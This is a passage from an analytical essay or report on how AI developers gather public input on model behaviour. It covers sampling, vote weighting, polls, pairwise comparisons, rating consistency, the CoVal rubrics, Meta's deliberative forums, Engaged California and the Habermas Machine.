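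LEXIMIN can't improve the chances in the example with 600 graduates, because a single exact quota already fixes them. To raise the graduates' chances, the organisers would have to loosen the quota. If they accepted up to 40 graduates, each graduate's chance could rise to 6.7 per cent, but the panel would match the population less closely. How much mismatch to accept is a value judgment, and the organisers should publish it before the draw.

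### What changes when the sample changes

Careful selection is worthwhile only if different people would give different answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence that they would. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. Participants first described themselves and how they thought AI should behave. They then held about six conversations each: two on anything they liked, two on something related to their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four AI models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with their favourite model.

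The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Meta's Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, while Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, because the regional samples were small. Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people disagreed considerably about which model was best. Rankings also depended on the topic, and one model did well on controversial subjects but poorly in ordinary conversation.

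Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody, using ratings from the representative British and American samples, and checked how much other people liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American data, all-male groups picked worse models for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people did at least as well as representative groups by the whole population's average rating, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

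The most popular model in the American sample was people's favourite in only 45 per cent of the comparisons that included it. So even a perfectly representative sample can produce a choice that most people would not have made for themselves.

These models are long out of date, and the instructions limited their answers to about 50 words, so the rankings themselves matter little. The participants were crowdworkers and skewed White, Western and educated. The study left out people who speak no English, so it may well understate how much opinion varies around the world.

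### Asking people who are usually left out

A representative sample of 100 Americans might include only one or two people of Southeast Asian descent, too few to show what worries that group. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead recruited only from groups that developers have tended to neglect. The 44 participants, all in the United States, came from four groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions, in which participants discussed sample chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot's answers were appropriate.

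In one sample conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships, and the chatbot replied that five years in industry meant the engineer was no longer "underprivileged". Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind turned such comments into 38 rules, including one against assuming anything about users that they have not stated. Outside experts checked the rules against the participants' original words.

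Bergman and colleagues then compared the result with the rules that developers had written for three models. Sparrow was an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table gives the share of each set that fell into four of their ten categories:

| Type of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
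| Respect human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The study shows that asking only 44 people from marginalised groups produced usable rules that developers had largely or entirely left out. It can't show that these groups care more about impartiality than about harm. All the sample conversations concerned harmful or biased speech about the participants' own groups, so participants had little reason to bring up weapons or the right to education. The study also had no comparison group from the majority population, so the differences might be between these communities and other Americans, or simply between members of the public and people who build chatbots.

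### How much each person counts

After choosing the participants, the organisers must decide how much weight to give each one. One person, one vote is the natural starting point, because any other scheme needs a reason to count some people more than others. In a global consultation, though, equal weighting lets the largest countries dominate.

Suppose a developer has 80 million users in one country, 15 million in a second and 5 million in a third. Most people in the first want the chatbot to give its opinion on request, and most people in the other two don't. If every person counts equally, the first country will probably get its way. If every country counts equally, the other two win with a fifth of the users, and each person in the smallest country has 16 times the weight of a person in the largest. Counting countries equally can be a reasonable way to prevent one culture from setting the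 defaults everywhere, but it treats each country as if it had one opinion and doesn't help minorities who are outvoted within their own country.

Weights can also arise by accident. Kirk and colleagues needed at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States to make those samples representative. Those two minimums equal about 40 per cent of all participants, but the two countries have about 5 per cent of the world's population. Pooling the data without adjusting it gives them far more weight than their share of the population, which is hard to defend.

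The third option is to weight people by their stake in the decision. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a model writes text that disproportionately affects a minority, raters from that minority might count for more. For example, 90 majority raters and ten minority raters might compare two answers about the minority. If 60 majority raters prefer the first answer and everyone else prefers the second, the first wins by 60 to 40. The second wins if each minority rater counts for more than three majority raters.

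Giving the ten more weight is attractive because they have to live with the consequences. But somebody must set the multiplier, and the result depends on it. Everyone also has an incentive to claim a large stake, including the people in the previous section who wanted to stop other adults from reading erotic fiction. A stake should therefore be defined by the effect on a person's own life rather than by how strongly they feel.

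Organisers can also give a group extra seats without giving it extra weight in the final vote. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, they could give it 30 seats in an assembly of 100, so that its members aren't isolated in the discussion. Each of those 30 members could then have a third of a vote, and each of the other 70 about 1.3 votes, so that the minority holds 10 per cent of the total. This seems a better default than weighting votes by stake, because other participants hear the minority's reasons and nobody has to put a number on how much its members will suffer.

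### Language models as stand-ins

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so one alternative is to ask a language model what they would say. Developers already use models in place of some raters. Meta and Alibaba have acknowledged, according to Chalkidis, that models now generate most of the data the companies use for this kind of training. Simulated participants serve a different purpose, which is to predict how, for example, a 60-year-old Kenyan farmer would answer a question about AI.

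A simulation of a group needs to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average. If half of a group strongly supports a rule and half strongly opposes it, a model that predicts 100 neutral answers gets the average right but misses the conflict. Demographic labels are also a weak guide to individuals. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who asked models essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, sometimes preferred different answers. A proper test of a simulation would compare the spread of its answers with the spread among real people, separately for each group, on questions the model could not have seen in training. The simulation would probably do worst for people who have written little online, who are often the people surveys miss.

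Even perfect predictions would not amount to consent. An exact forecast of an election would not give the predicted winner any right to govern, because the voters would not have authorised anything. Real participants can also say that the question is badly framed, change their minds after hearing an argument, or refuse to take part. A simulated farmer can do these things only in the sense that a model may generate text to that effect, and a developer who finds the text inconvenient can rerun the model with a different prompt. The real farmer may not know that anyone has claimed to represent her.

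A reasonable defence of simulations is that nobody consents to most of a chatbot's answers anyway, and a reward model already extrapolates from a few raters to everyone else. If the alternative is an engineer's guess about what Kenyan farmers want, a prediction that researchers have checked against real answers is an improvement. This is a good argument for using simulations to improve a product or to find confusing questions before a survey goes out. Simulations could also suggest which groups are likely to disagree, so that organisers know whom to recruit.

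## Asking the question: polls, comparisons, ratings and written criteria

Even a perfectly chosen sample can give misleading answers, because what people appear to want depends partly on how they are asked. A developer would learn different things from the same thousand people by polling them about basic income, having them choose between two chatbot answers on the subject, having them score one answer, or asking them to describe a good one.

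### Polls

In a poll, participants pick from a few fixed answers. This takes seconds, so pollsters can afford large, representative samples. The weakness is that the pollster writes both the question and the answers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five American polls from 2026 on roughly the same subject:

| Pollster and month | What it asked | Answer counted | Share |
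|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | What companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | Stop or slow down | 77% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | Too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | How fast AI technology is developing in the US | Too fast | 64% |
| Fox News, January | How fast the use of AI is moving in the US | Too quickly | 59% |
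| CBS News/YouGov, September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | Stop or slow down | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, within two weeks of each other. Thirty per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop, the highest figure, compared with 12 per cent for CBS, the lowest. Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason and implies that the pause will end. CBS's options gave no reason and didn't imply an end. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are too small to explain the gap. But the polls questioned different people, and the news may have changed some minds in the week between them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording exactly.

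The other three pollsters asked for people's opinion of AI's pace, while CBS asked what companies should do about it. Between 54 and 59 per cent of Republicans told the three pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but only 41 per cent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Someone may dislike the pace and still want American companies to stay ahead of China, which is President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown. A government that cited "too fast" answers as support for a pause would be counting some people who oppose one.

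Polls of this kind also show little about how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, so the organisation had no obvious reason to play the issue down.

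Pollsters can test how firm an opinion is by asking whether people still hold it when they consider a drawback. Fathom (2026), an American non-profit that works on AI governance, asked people to rate 20 principles, then to weigh them against stated drawbacks (for example, verifying AI systems "even if it slows innovation"), and finally to choose between competing principles. Fathom says support barely moved when the drawbacks were included, with 86 per cent still calling trust and verification important and 87 per cent saying the same of accountability.

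These drawbacks were mild, however. Fathom paired accountability with legal risk for companies, which most respondents would not expect to face themselves, and "slows innovation" is too vague for people to know what they would have to go without. They might answer differently if verification meant waiting another year for a better cancer test. Fathom did find a drawback that people minded. Although 83 per cent wanted to slow frontier AI until its risks were better understood, support fell sharply if the United States had to give up control over its own AI decisions to international coordination. Fathom published these results while state legislatures were considering a verification scheme of the kind it favours, so it would be useful for someone without that interest to repeat the test with more serious drawbacks.

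Repeating a question helps with the wording problem, because a slanted question is probably slanted by about the same amount each time. Fathom reports that people gave the same ranking of whom they trusted to lead on AI in all three rounds of its polling, with independent experts first and elected officials last. Recurring surveys across several countries can also track changes, but differences between countries are harder to interpret because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing.

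### Wiki surveys

A wiki survey lets participants add to the list of options. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on technology, used one to ask 1,000 Americans about AI risks, as it describes in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. Participants saw pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They voted for the ending they preferred in each pair and could submit their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and each statement's score depended on how often it won.

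All five top-scoring statements came from participants, which is good evidence that the organisers' list had missed something. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and that over-reliance on something they don't understand was "a huge concern". The lowest-ranked was that we should get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

The 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs, far more than anyone could judge, so the result is a ranking for the whole group, not for any one person. The ranking shows only relative support, so a statement that everybody supports will still lose to alternatives they support more. The top statement also combines two ideas, so people may have voted for it because they favor public education or because they oppose dependence on machines.

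The three categories with the highest average scores were oversight, understanding and governance, so the organisers concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. But general statements have an advantage in this format. Suppose one participant worries most about fraud and another about weapons. Each might prefer "someone should oversee AI" to the other's concern, so oversight can win votes from both without being either person's main worry. Two of these categories also contained only five statements each, so their averages depended heavily on which statements people happened to write.

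Moderation also limited the results. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, along with statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". People who held that view could take part only by choosing among ways to make AI safe. It would have been better to report separately how many people wrote such statements.

Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which she thought had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Her comment explains the worry about over-reliance much better than its score of 67 does. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation, but its published response didn't name any decision that the exercise had changed.

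### What a choice between two answers hides

Preference training also relies on pairwise comparisons, and raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. These figures leave out pairs on which every rater was neutral or had only a slight preference.

It is hard to know what to do about a disagreement without knowing what caused it. Suppose 100 people each choose once between a warm answer and a blunt one, and the vote splits 50–50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that at least three very different populations could have produced this result:

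| Population | One forced choice each | If the same people choose again | If people may say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50–50 | Half switch | Nobody says it |
| Half always want warm, half always want blunt | 50–50 | Nobody switches | Nobody says it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | Half switch | Everybody says it |

More votes would not help tell the three populations apart, because each would still split 50–50. Yet a developer should treat them differently. If people waver, the developer can average over many answers. If there are two firm camps, it might give each a different default. If nobody has a preference, it should ask a better question or leave the matter alone.

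Asking people the same question again shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Their measure of lasting disagreement, which runs from 0 to 1, is twice the gap between these rates. For example, if there are two equal camps whose members choose their own side 80 per cent of the time, two people picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time, while one person gives different answers on two occasions 32 per cent of the time. The gap is 18 percentage points, or 0.18, so lasting disagreement is 0.36. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

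Saravanan and colleagues tested this method only on synthetic data, and real people may not behave as it assumes. It assumes that people without a preference choose at random, but they may pick whichever answer comes first. It also treats repeated answers as independent, so if someone remembers their earlier choice and sticks to it, their preference will seem firmer than it is.

A firm preference isn't necessarily a strong one. A person may choose the warm answer every time and hardly care. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between strong opposing preferences, so it can't show whether an answer is broadly acceptable or leaves half the population very unhappy. (This missing information also limits how well any rule can serve people overall.)

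### How two comparisons can recover intensity

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person can be enough to fill this gap, under certain conditions. Suppose answers differ only in how detailed and how warm they are. Each person gives each quality a weight, which is negative if they dislike it, and prefers the answer with the higher weighted total. Now compare two populations of 100 people:

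- In the mixed population, 25 people like detail and warmth, 25 like detail and bluntness, 25 like brevity and warmth, and 25 like brevity and bluntness.
- In the divided population, 50 people like detail and warmth and 50 like brevity and bluntness.

If each person answers one question, both populations split 50–50 on detail and 50–50 on warmth. Trying other pairs of answers doesn't distinguish the populations either, because everyone in each population has an exact opposite who votes the other way. But if each person answers both questions, the mixed population produces four equal groups and the divided one produces two.

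The weights also show how strongly people feel. Someone who puts nearly all their weight on detail cares a lot whether an answer is long or short, but barely cares whether it is warm. A developer who knows how many people have each set of weights can therefore work out how many feel strongly about any pair of answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, however many qualities there are, if the developer can vary the questions and sample enough people. In their model, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit, but not to find out how unequally that benefit is shared.

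The proof depends on several conditions:

- *Simple weights.* Each quality must add to or subtract from an answer's appeal independently. Someone who likes warmth only in short answers doesn't fit.
- *Free choice of questions.* The developer must be able to write two answers that differ in any combination of qualities it wants to test.
- *Linked answers.* The developer must know which two choices came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect preference data without keeping this information.
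- *Equal overall strength.* The model gives everyone's weights the same total size, so it cannot tell a person who cares a great deal about everything from a person who cares little about anything.

The most important assumption for a public consultation is that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. Two comparisons can show what a person cares about more or less, but the model assumes this equality between people rather than measuring it. The assumption may be fair, since it stops people from gaining influence by being more upset, but it is a moral choice and not something the data show.

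Linking answers takes little effort, and so does letting people indicate whether their preference is strong. Ge and colleagues show that a single comparison is also enough if people can do this. Two further options, described by Halpern and colleagues, are to ask for the best of three answers and to record how long people take to choose. A quick choice may mean a strong preference, but it may also mean that the person didn't read the answers.

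### Ratings, and whether people repeat them

Scores can show how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, but they are hard to compare between people because people use scales differently. Suppose a generous rater gives two answers 95 and 85, and a strict rater gives them 40 and 60. The averages are 67.5 and 72.5, so the strict rater's preferred answer wins. The strict rater may feel more strongly, or may just use more of the scale.

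Ratings can also contradict choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which people chose one option but rated the other higher. It also cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier and later answers often had little relation. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

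To see whether this happens with AI, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to identical or similar material. In PRISM, an international collection of chatbot ratings, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those, the material was identical. One person gave a chatbot's standard greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

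Ghafouri and colleagues think people have no real preference about a greeting, whereas a neutral answer about a celebrity can seem either balanced or evasive, so its score depends on which of these comes to mind. That is plausible, but PRISM participants usually rated several answers side by side, so a greeting could have scored 10 because the answers shown with it were better.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, comes closer to testing whether people give the same moral answer twice. Its 100 participants rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, and a few of the requests meant the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent requests, 71 per cent were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most people's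 moral ratings were fairly stable, but a developer that asks only once cannot tell which people's ratings would change. The dataset has only three pairs of equivalent requests, so the percentages could easily be different for requests on other subjects.

Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness, but they leave open whether filtering produces better models. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent without being thoughtful, so filtering for consistency may favour strict people whether or not they are right. It seems safer to repeat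 a few questions, let people say they have no opinion, and publish the results with and without the unstable answers.

Repeating a question won't show whether raters interpret it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can give consistent answers, and nobody will find out that they are answering different questions unless someone asks them what they meant.

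### Written criteria: CoVal

OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and gave each of them up to 20 invented requests on contested subjects. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Negative ratings meant "avoid this", and ratings further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

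After language models helped remove unusable entries, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria for one request form a rubric, a list of what a good answer should do and avoid. One request asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants gave criteria that a choice between two answers would not have revealed. They wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and serious attention to whether a basic income makes people work less, and they did not want any hint that poor people are lazy.

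Hitzig and colleagues released two versions. The full version includes conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four criteria per request, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. On basic income, for example, one participant wanted the model to give the positives and negatives "to come to its conclusion", while another wanted users to reach their own. The core version keeps only the view that users should decide.

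Averaging can remove a controversial criterion even before anyone checks for conflicts. Suppose 17 people rate "take no side", and ten give it 8 while seven give it −8, for an average of 1.4. If all 17 give "define basic income" a 3, that criterion ranks higher, although nobody cares much about it. The average hides how strongly people on both sides felt, even though their individual ratings showed it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

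The full version has a different weighting problem. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 contributes 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10. Other participants never saw these written-in criteria, so they could not bring down the average rating. The formula protects unusual ideas, but it gives a lot of influence to people who write criteria and rate them highly.

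To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. They compared three answers to each request: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be generally clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different rubric scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The crowd's average ranking put the higher-scoring answer first about 75 per cent of the time.

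Both figures can be true because people disagree. Suppose 100 people judge each of four pairs of answers, and every pair splits them 70 to 30. A rubric that favours the majority's choice on only three of the pairs matches the majority on 75 per cent of pairs. But it matches 70 people's choices on each of those three pairs and 30 on the fourth, which is 240 out of 400, or 60 per cent. Even a rubric that always matched the majority would match only 70 per cent of individual choices. The 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of people get the answer they want.

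The core version did as well as the full one in this test, with 76 per cent against 75. A summary of the majority's views should predict the majority's ranking well, so this doesn't show that the conflicting criteria were unimportant. The result also depends on the answers compared, one of which the researchers had rewritten to fit the rubric. On the four original answers, the match with the crowd was only 61 per cent for the full version and 58 per cent for the core, although Hitzig and colleagues warn that figures from different sets of answers are hard to compare.

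The rubrics are more convincing as a way to make disagreements visible. In one case, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". The core rubric tells the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These instructions conflict if the parent believes otherwise, even though the core rubric is supposed to contain only compatible criteria. A reward model would hide this conflict in a single number, but anyone reading the rubric can see both criteria and object to one. The participants had no chance to do so, because each worked alone and never heard why someone else had rated a criterion at −10.

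## Letting participants learn and argue before they answer

Deliberation lets participants hear such reasons before they answer. They read about the issue, discuss it with people who disagree and question experts. This could be useful for questions about AI because many people have never thought about, say, how human a chatbot should seem, and a survey would record only their first reaction.

### How a deliberative poll works

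The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a subject. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which he directs, has run several on AI with Meta, under the name Community Forums. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the one held in October 2023, on how chatbots should treat their users:

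1. *Sample.* The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they would be interested in taking part.
2. *First questionnaire.* Participants gave their opinions on a list of proposals, rating most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. *Briefing.* They received background material with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
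4. *Small groups.* They discussed the proposals by video over a weekend. Software ran the conversation: it kept a queue of speakers, nudged people who had said nothing, intervened if someone was rude and moved the group through the agenda.
5. *Questions to experts.* Each group agreed on questions, and panels of experts with competing views answered them in front of everyone.
6. *Second questionnaire.* Participants rated the proposals again.
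7. *Control group.* Another 1,108 people answered both questionnaires but got no briefing and joined no discussion.

The control group is needed because opinions can change without a forum, for example after a news story. American participants' average rating for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, but the American control group's rating also fell by 0.37, so the forum can account for only about 0.6 points of the drop. German participants' rating fell by 0.91 points and their control group's by 0.45, a difference small enough to be chance.

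YouGov drew the sample, which is random in principle, from people who had already signed up to answer surveys, and fewer than one in ten of those it interviewed attended the forum. It weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues say that the results therefore apply to the general public. They also note that participants and controls held similar views before the forum in three of the four countries. But the controls had also expressed interest in the forum, so we can't tell from this comparison whether either group resembled the 10,868 people who weren't interested.

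### What a citizens' assembly does differently

Citizens' assemblies also choose people by lottery, brief them and let them question experts. They usually meet for longer, and their members write and vote on recommendations. Rose mentions one in Snohomish, Washington, on AI.

An assembly can propose an option that the organisers had not thought of. A deliberative poll on the basic income question might ask whether a chatbot should argue for a side, summarise both or decline. An assembly could recommend that the chatbot summarise both sides but say plainly what trials of basic income have found. A government can then accept or reject that text, whereas it would still have to interpret the percentages from a poll.

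However, writing a joint text puts pressure on people to agree. Someone who dislikes a recommendation may let it through because it is late and everyone else wants to finish. Poll respondents answer separately, so they don't have to compromise. Assemblies also don't necessarily measure members' opinions at the start, and without that nobody can tell what the discussion changed.

### What changed at the forums

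Stanford has published results from four forums on AI. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the second, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on the third. The lab's *People Shaping AI* covers the fourth, which Meta ran with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
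| October 2024 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses | United States | 319 |
| November 2025 | AI agents (six companies) | India, United States | 503 |

Most answers changed little. In 2023 Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States they found an effect on only four proposals. They count the unchanged answers as results too, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments on the other side. For example, more than two-thirds of participants in every country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, both before and after the weekend.

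Some answers did move a long way. These are among the largest shifts, without any adjustment for the control groups:

| Proposal | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI glasses should always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture (US, 2025) | Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there (US, 2025) | Support | 62.7% | 80.4% |
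| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public (US, 2025) | Oppose | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know (US, 2023) | Oppose | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike (Spain, 2023) | Support | 37.7% | 53.7% |

Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2.2. The share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle by 6.4. So the forum mainly helped people without a view to form one, which is reasonable but less impressive than persuading people to change sides.

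The German results from 2023 need the most caution. Participants and controls already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. The largest effect was a 1.0-point rise, relative to controls, in support for chatbots taking information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants started 0.7 points below the controls. Their support rose by about 0.5 points, while support among the controls, who did not attend the forum, fell by about 0.5, so about half of the effect came from the change in the controls. If the starting gap was partly an accident of sampling, some of it would probably have closed without the forum.

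At the forum with six companies, participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical or financial ones. They were more willing to accept these riskier uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking users about their norms instead of guessing them.

### What the companies did with the results

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the first forum guided its notices telling users about AI activity, its approach to what chatbots remember, and a more neutral default for its agents. It describes an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it, which is accurate, since between 74 and 84 per cent in each country agreed. Support was higher still for a version that also let users see and delete their history.

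The account doesn't mention romance, although limiting chatbots to friendship was one of the most popular proposals in all four countries. It also relies on words such as "informed" and "helped", which would be true even if the forum changed none of Meta's decisions. A company could show that participants influenced it by publishing its plans beforehand and then reporting which ones the results changed.

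Meta promised to disclose more after the 2024 forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The lab also planned calls to tell past participants what Meta had done. But Meta's page on that forum, updated in March 2026, and its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* both list what participants wanted without naming any product that changed as a result. Meta says elsewhere that forums often deal with long-term questions and that their effects can take time to appear. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Meta's partner Cohere, said the results underscored the importance of areas Cohere was already working on. The lab plans another forum with more companies for 2026.

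Meta also says it can return to the 2023 results for lasting guidance. Some opinions have changed a good deal since then. Among American participants who had not yet deliberated, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 49.8 per cent in 2023 to 38.2 per cent in 2025. Views about privacy may be more stable than views about AI in general, but Meta would have to ask again to find out.

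### Engaged California

California tried a version open to anyone in the state. In 2026, Engaged California, a programme the state's Office of Data and Innovation runs to collect residents' views on policy, asked them about AI and work. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July. People signed up online, described how AI affected their work and suggested what the government should do.

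They could also volunteer for the second stage, a series of small online discussions with a facilitator. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) explains that the state would choose among these volunteers by lottery and take the topics from the questionnaire. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) adds that the smaller group should reflect the state's workforce. The workforce differs from the state's population, which also includes pensioners and children.

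The state published its report on 13 October. As Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes it, three priorities had the most support:

- making AI companies answer for any harm they do
- limiting the damage that AI's demand for resources does to residents and nature
- safety rules on the places and ways in which people may use AI

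The state had asked about work, but none of these is specifically about jobs. An open question may have let people raise what mattered to them, as the wiki survey on AI risks did, or most of the people who signed up may already have had strong views about AI companies and data centres.

Because participants chose to sign up, their priorities can't show how many Californians share them or would rank them first. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 residents are very worried about AI, and 5 per cent of them sign up, compared with 1 per cent of everybody else. That gives 100 worried participants and 80 others, so worried people make up 56 per cent of the participants but only 20 per cent of the residents. Choosing a discussion group from these participants by lottery would leave the share of worried people about the same, even if the state balanced the group by age and occupation. The priorities are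 still useful as a list of concerns that some Californians have.

The exercise has more official backing than Meta's forums. Cosio Moreno and Krumrei quote an executive order on AI and jobs that Newsom issued in May. It requires state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", though the agencies will presumably decide what is practicable.

### The Habermas Machine

All these discussions require people to be free at the same time, and only a handful can talk in each group. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that replaces the conversation with written messages and a language model. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based the legitimacy of decisions on free discussion between equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in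 the journal *Science*, tested it on political questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft.
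5. The members read it and write critiques.
6. The language model uses the opinions and critiques to draft revised statements, and the system selects among them in the same way.

The voting rule tends to pick compromises. Suppose a group of five has three drafts: one for voting at 16, one for voting at 16 in local elections only, and one for keeping the age at 18. The second model predicts that two members would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth would put local elections first and voting at 16 second. The local elections draft wins even though only one member would rank it first, because three of the five would prefer it to voting at 16 and three would prefer it to keeping the age at 18.

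More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This lead is modest, since 50 per cent would be a tie and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question.

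Tessler and colleagues then repeated the exercise as an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample and got similar results, so the first result is less likely to have depended on who happened to sign up. But the same team was still testing its own system in one country, so there is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators, or how it would do on questions where the two sides distrust each other more.

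One criticism is that the participants never talk to each other. They can't ask what somebody meant, and they may not come to understand people they disagree with, although such understanding is one reason to deliberate. Habermas cared about which argument was better, whereas the machine is designed to produce a statement that people will endorse. Those aims can conflict, because people often endorse a vague statement more readily than a true one. The system also doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe the same falsehood, the group statement may repeat it.

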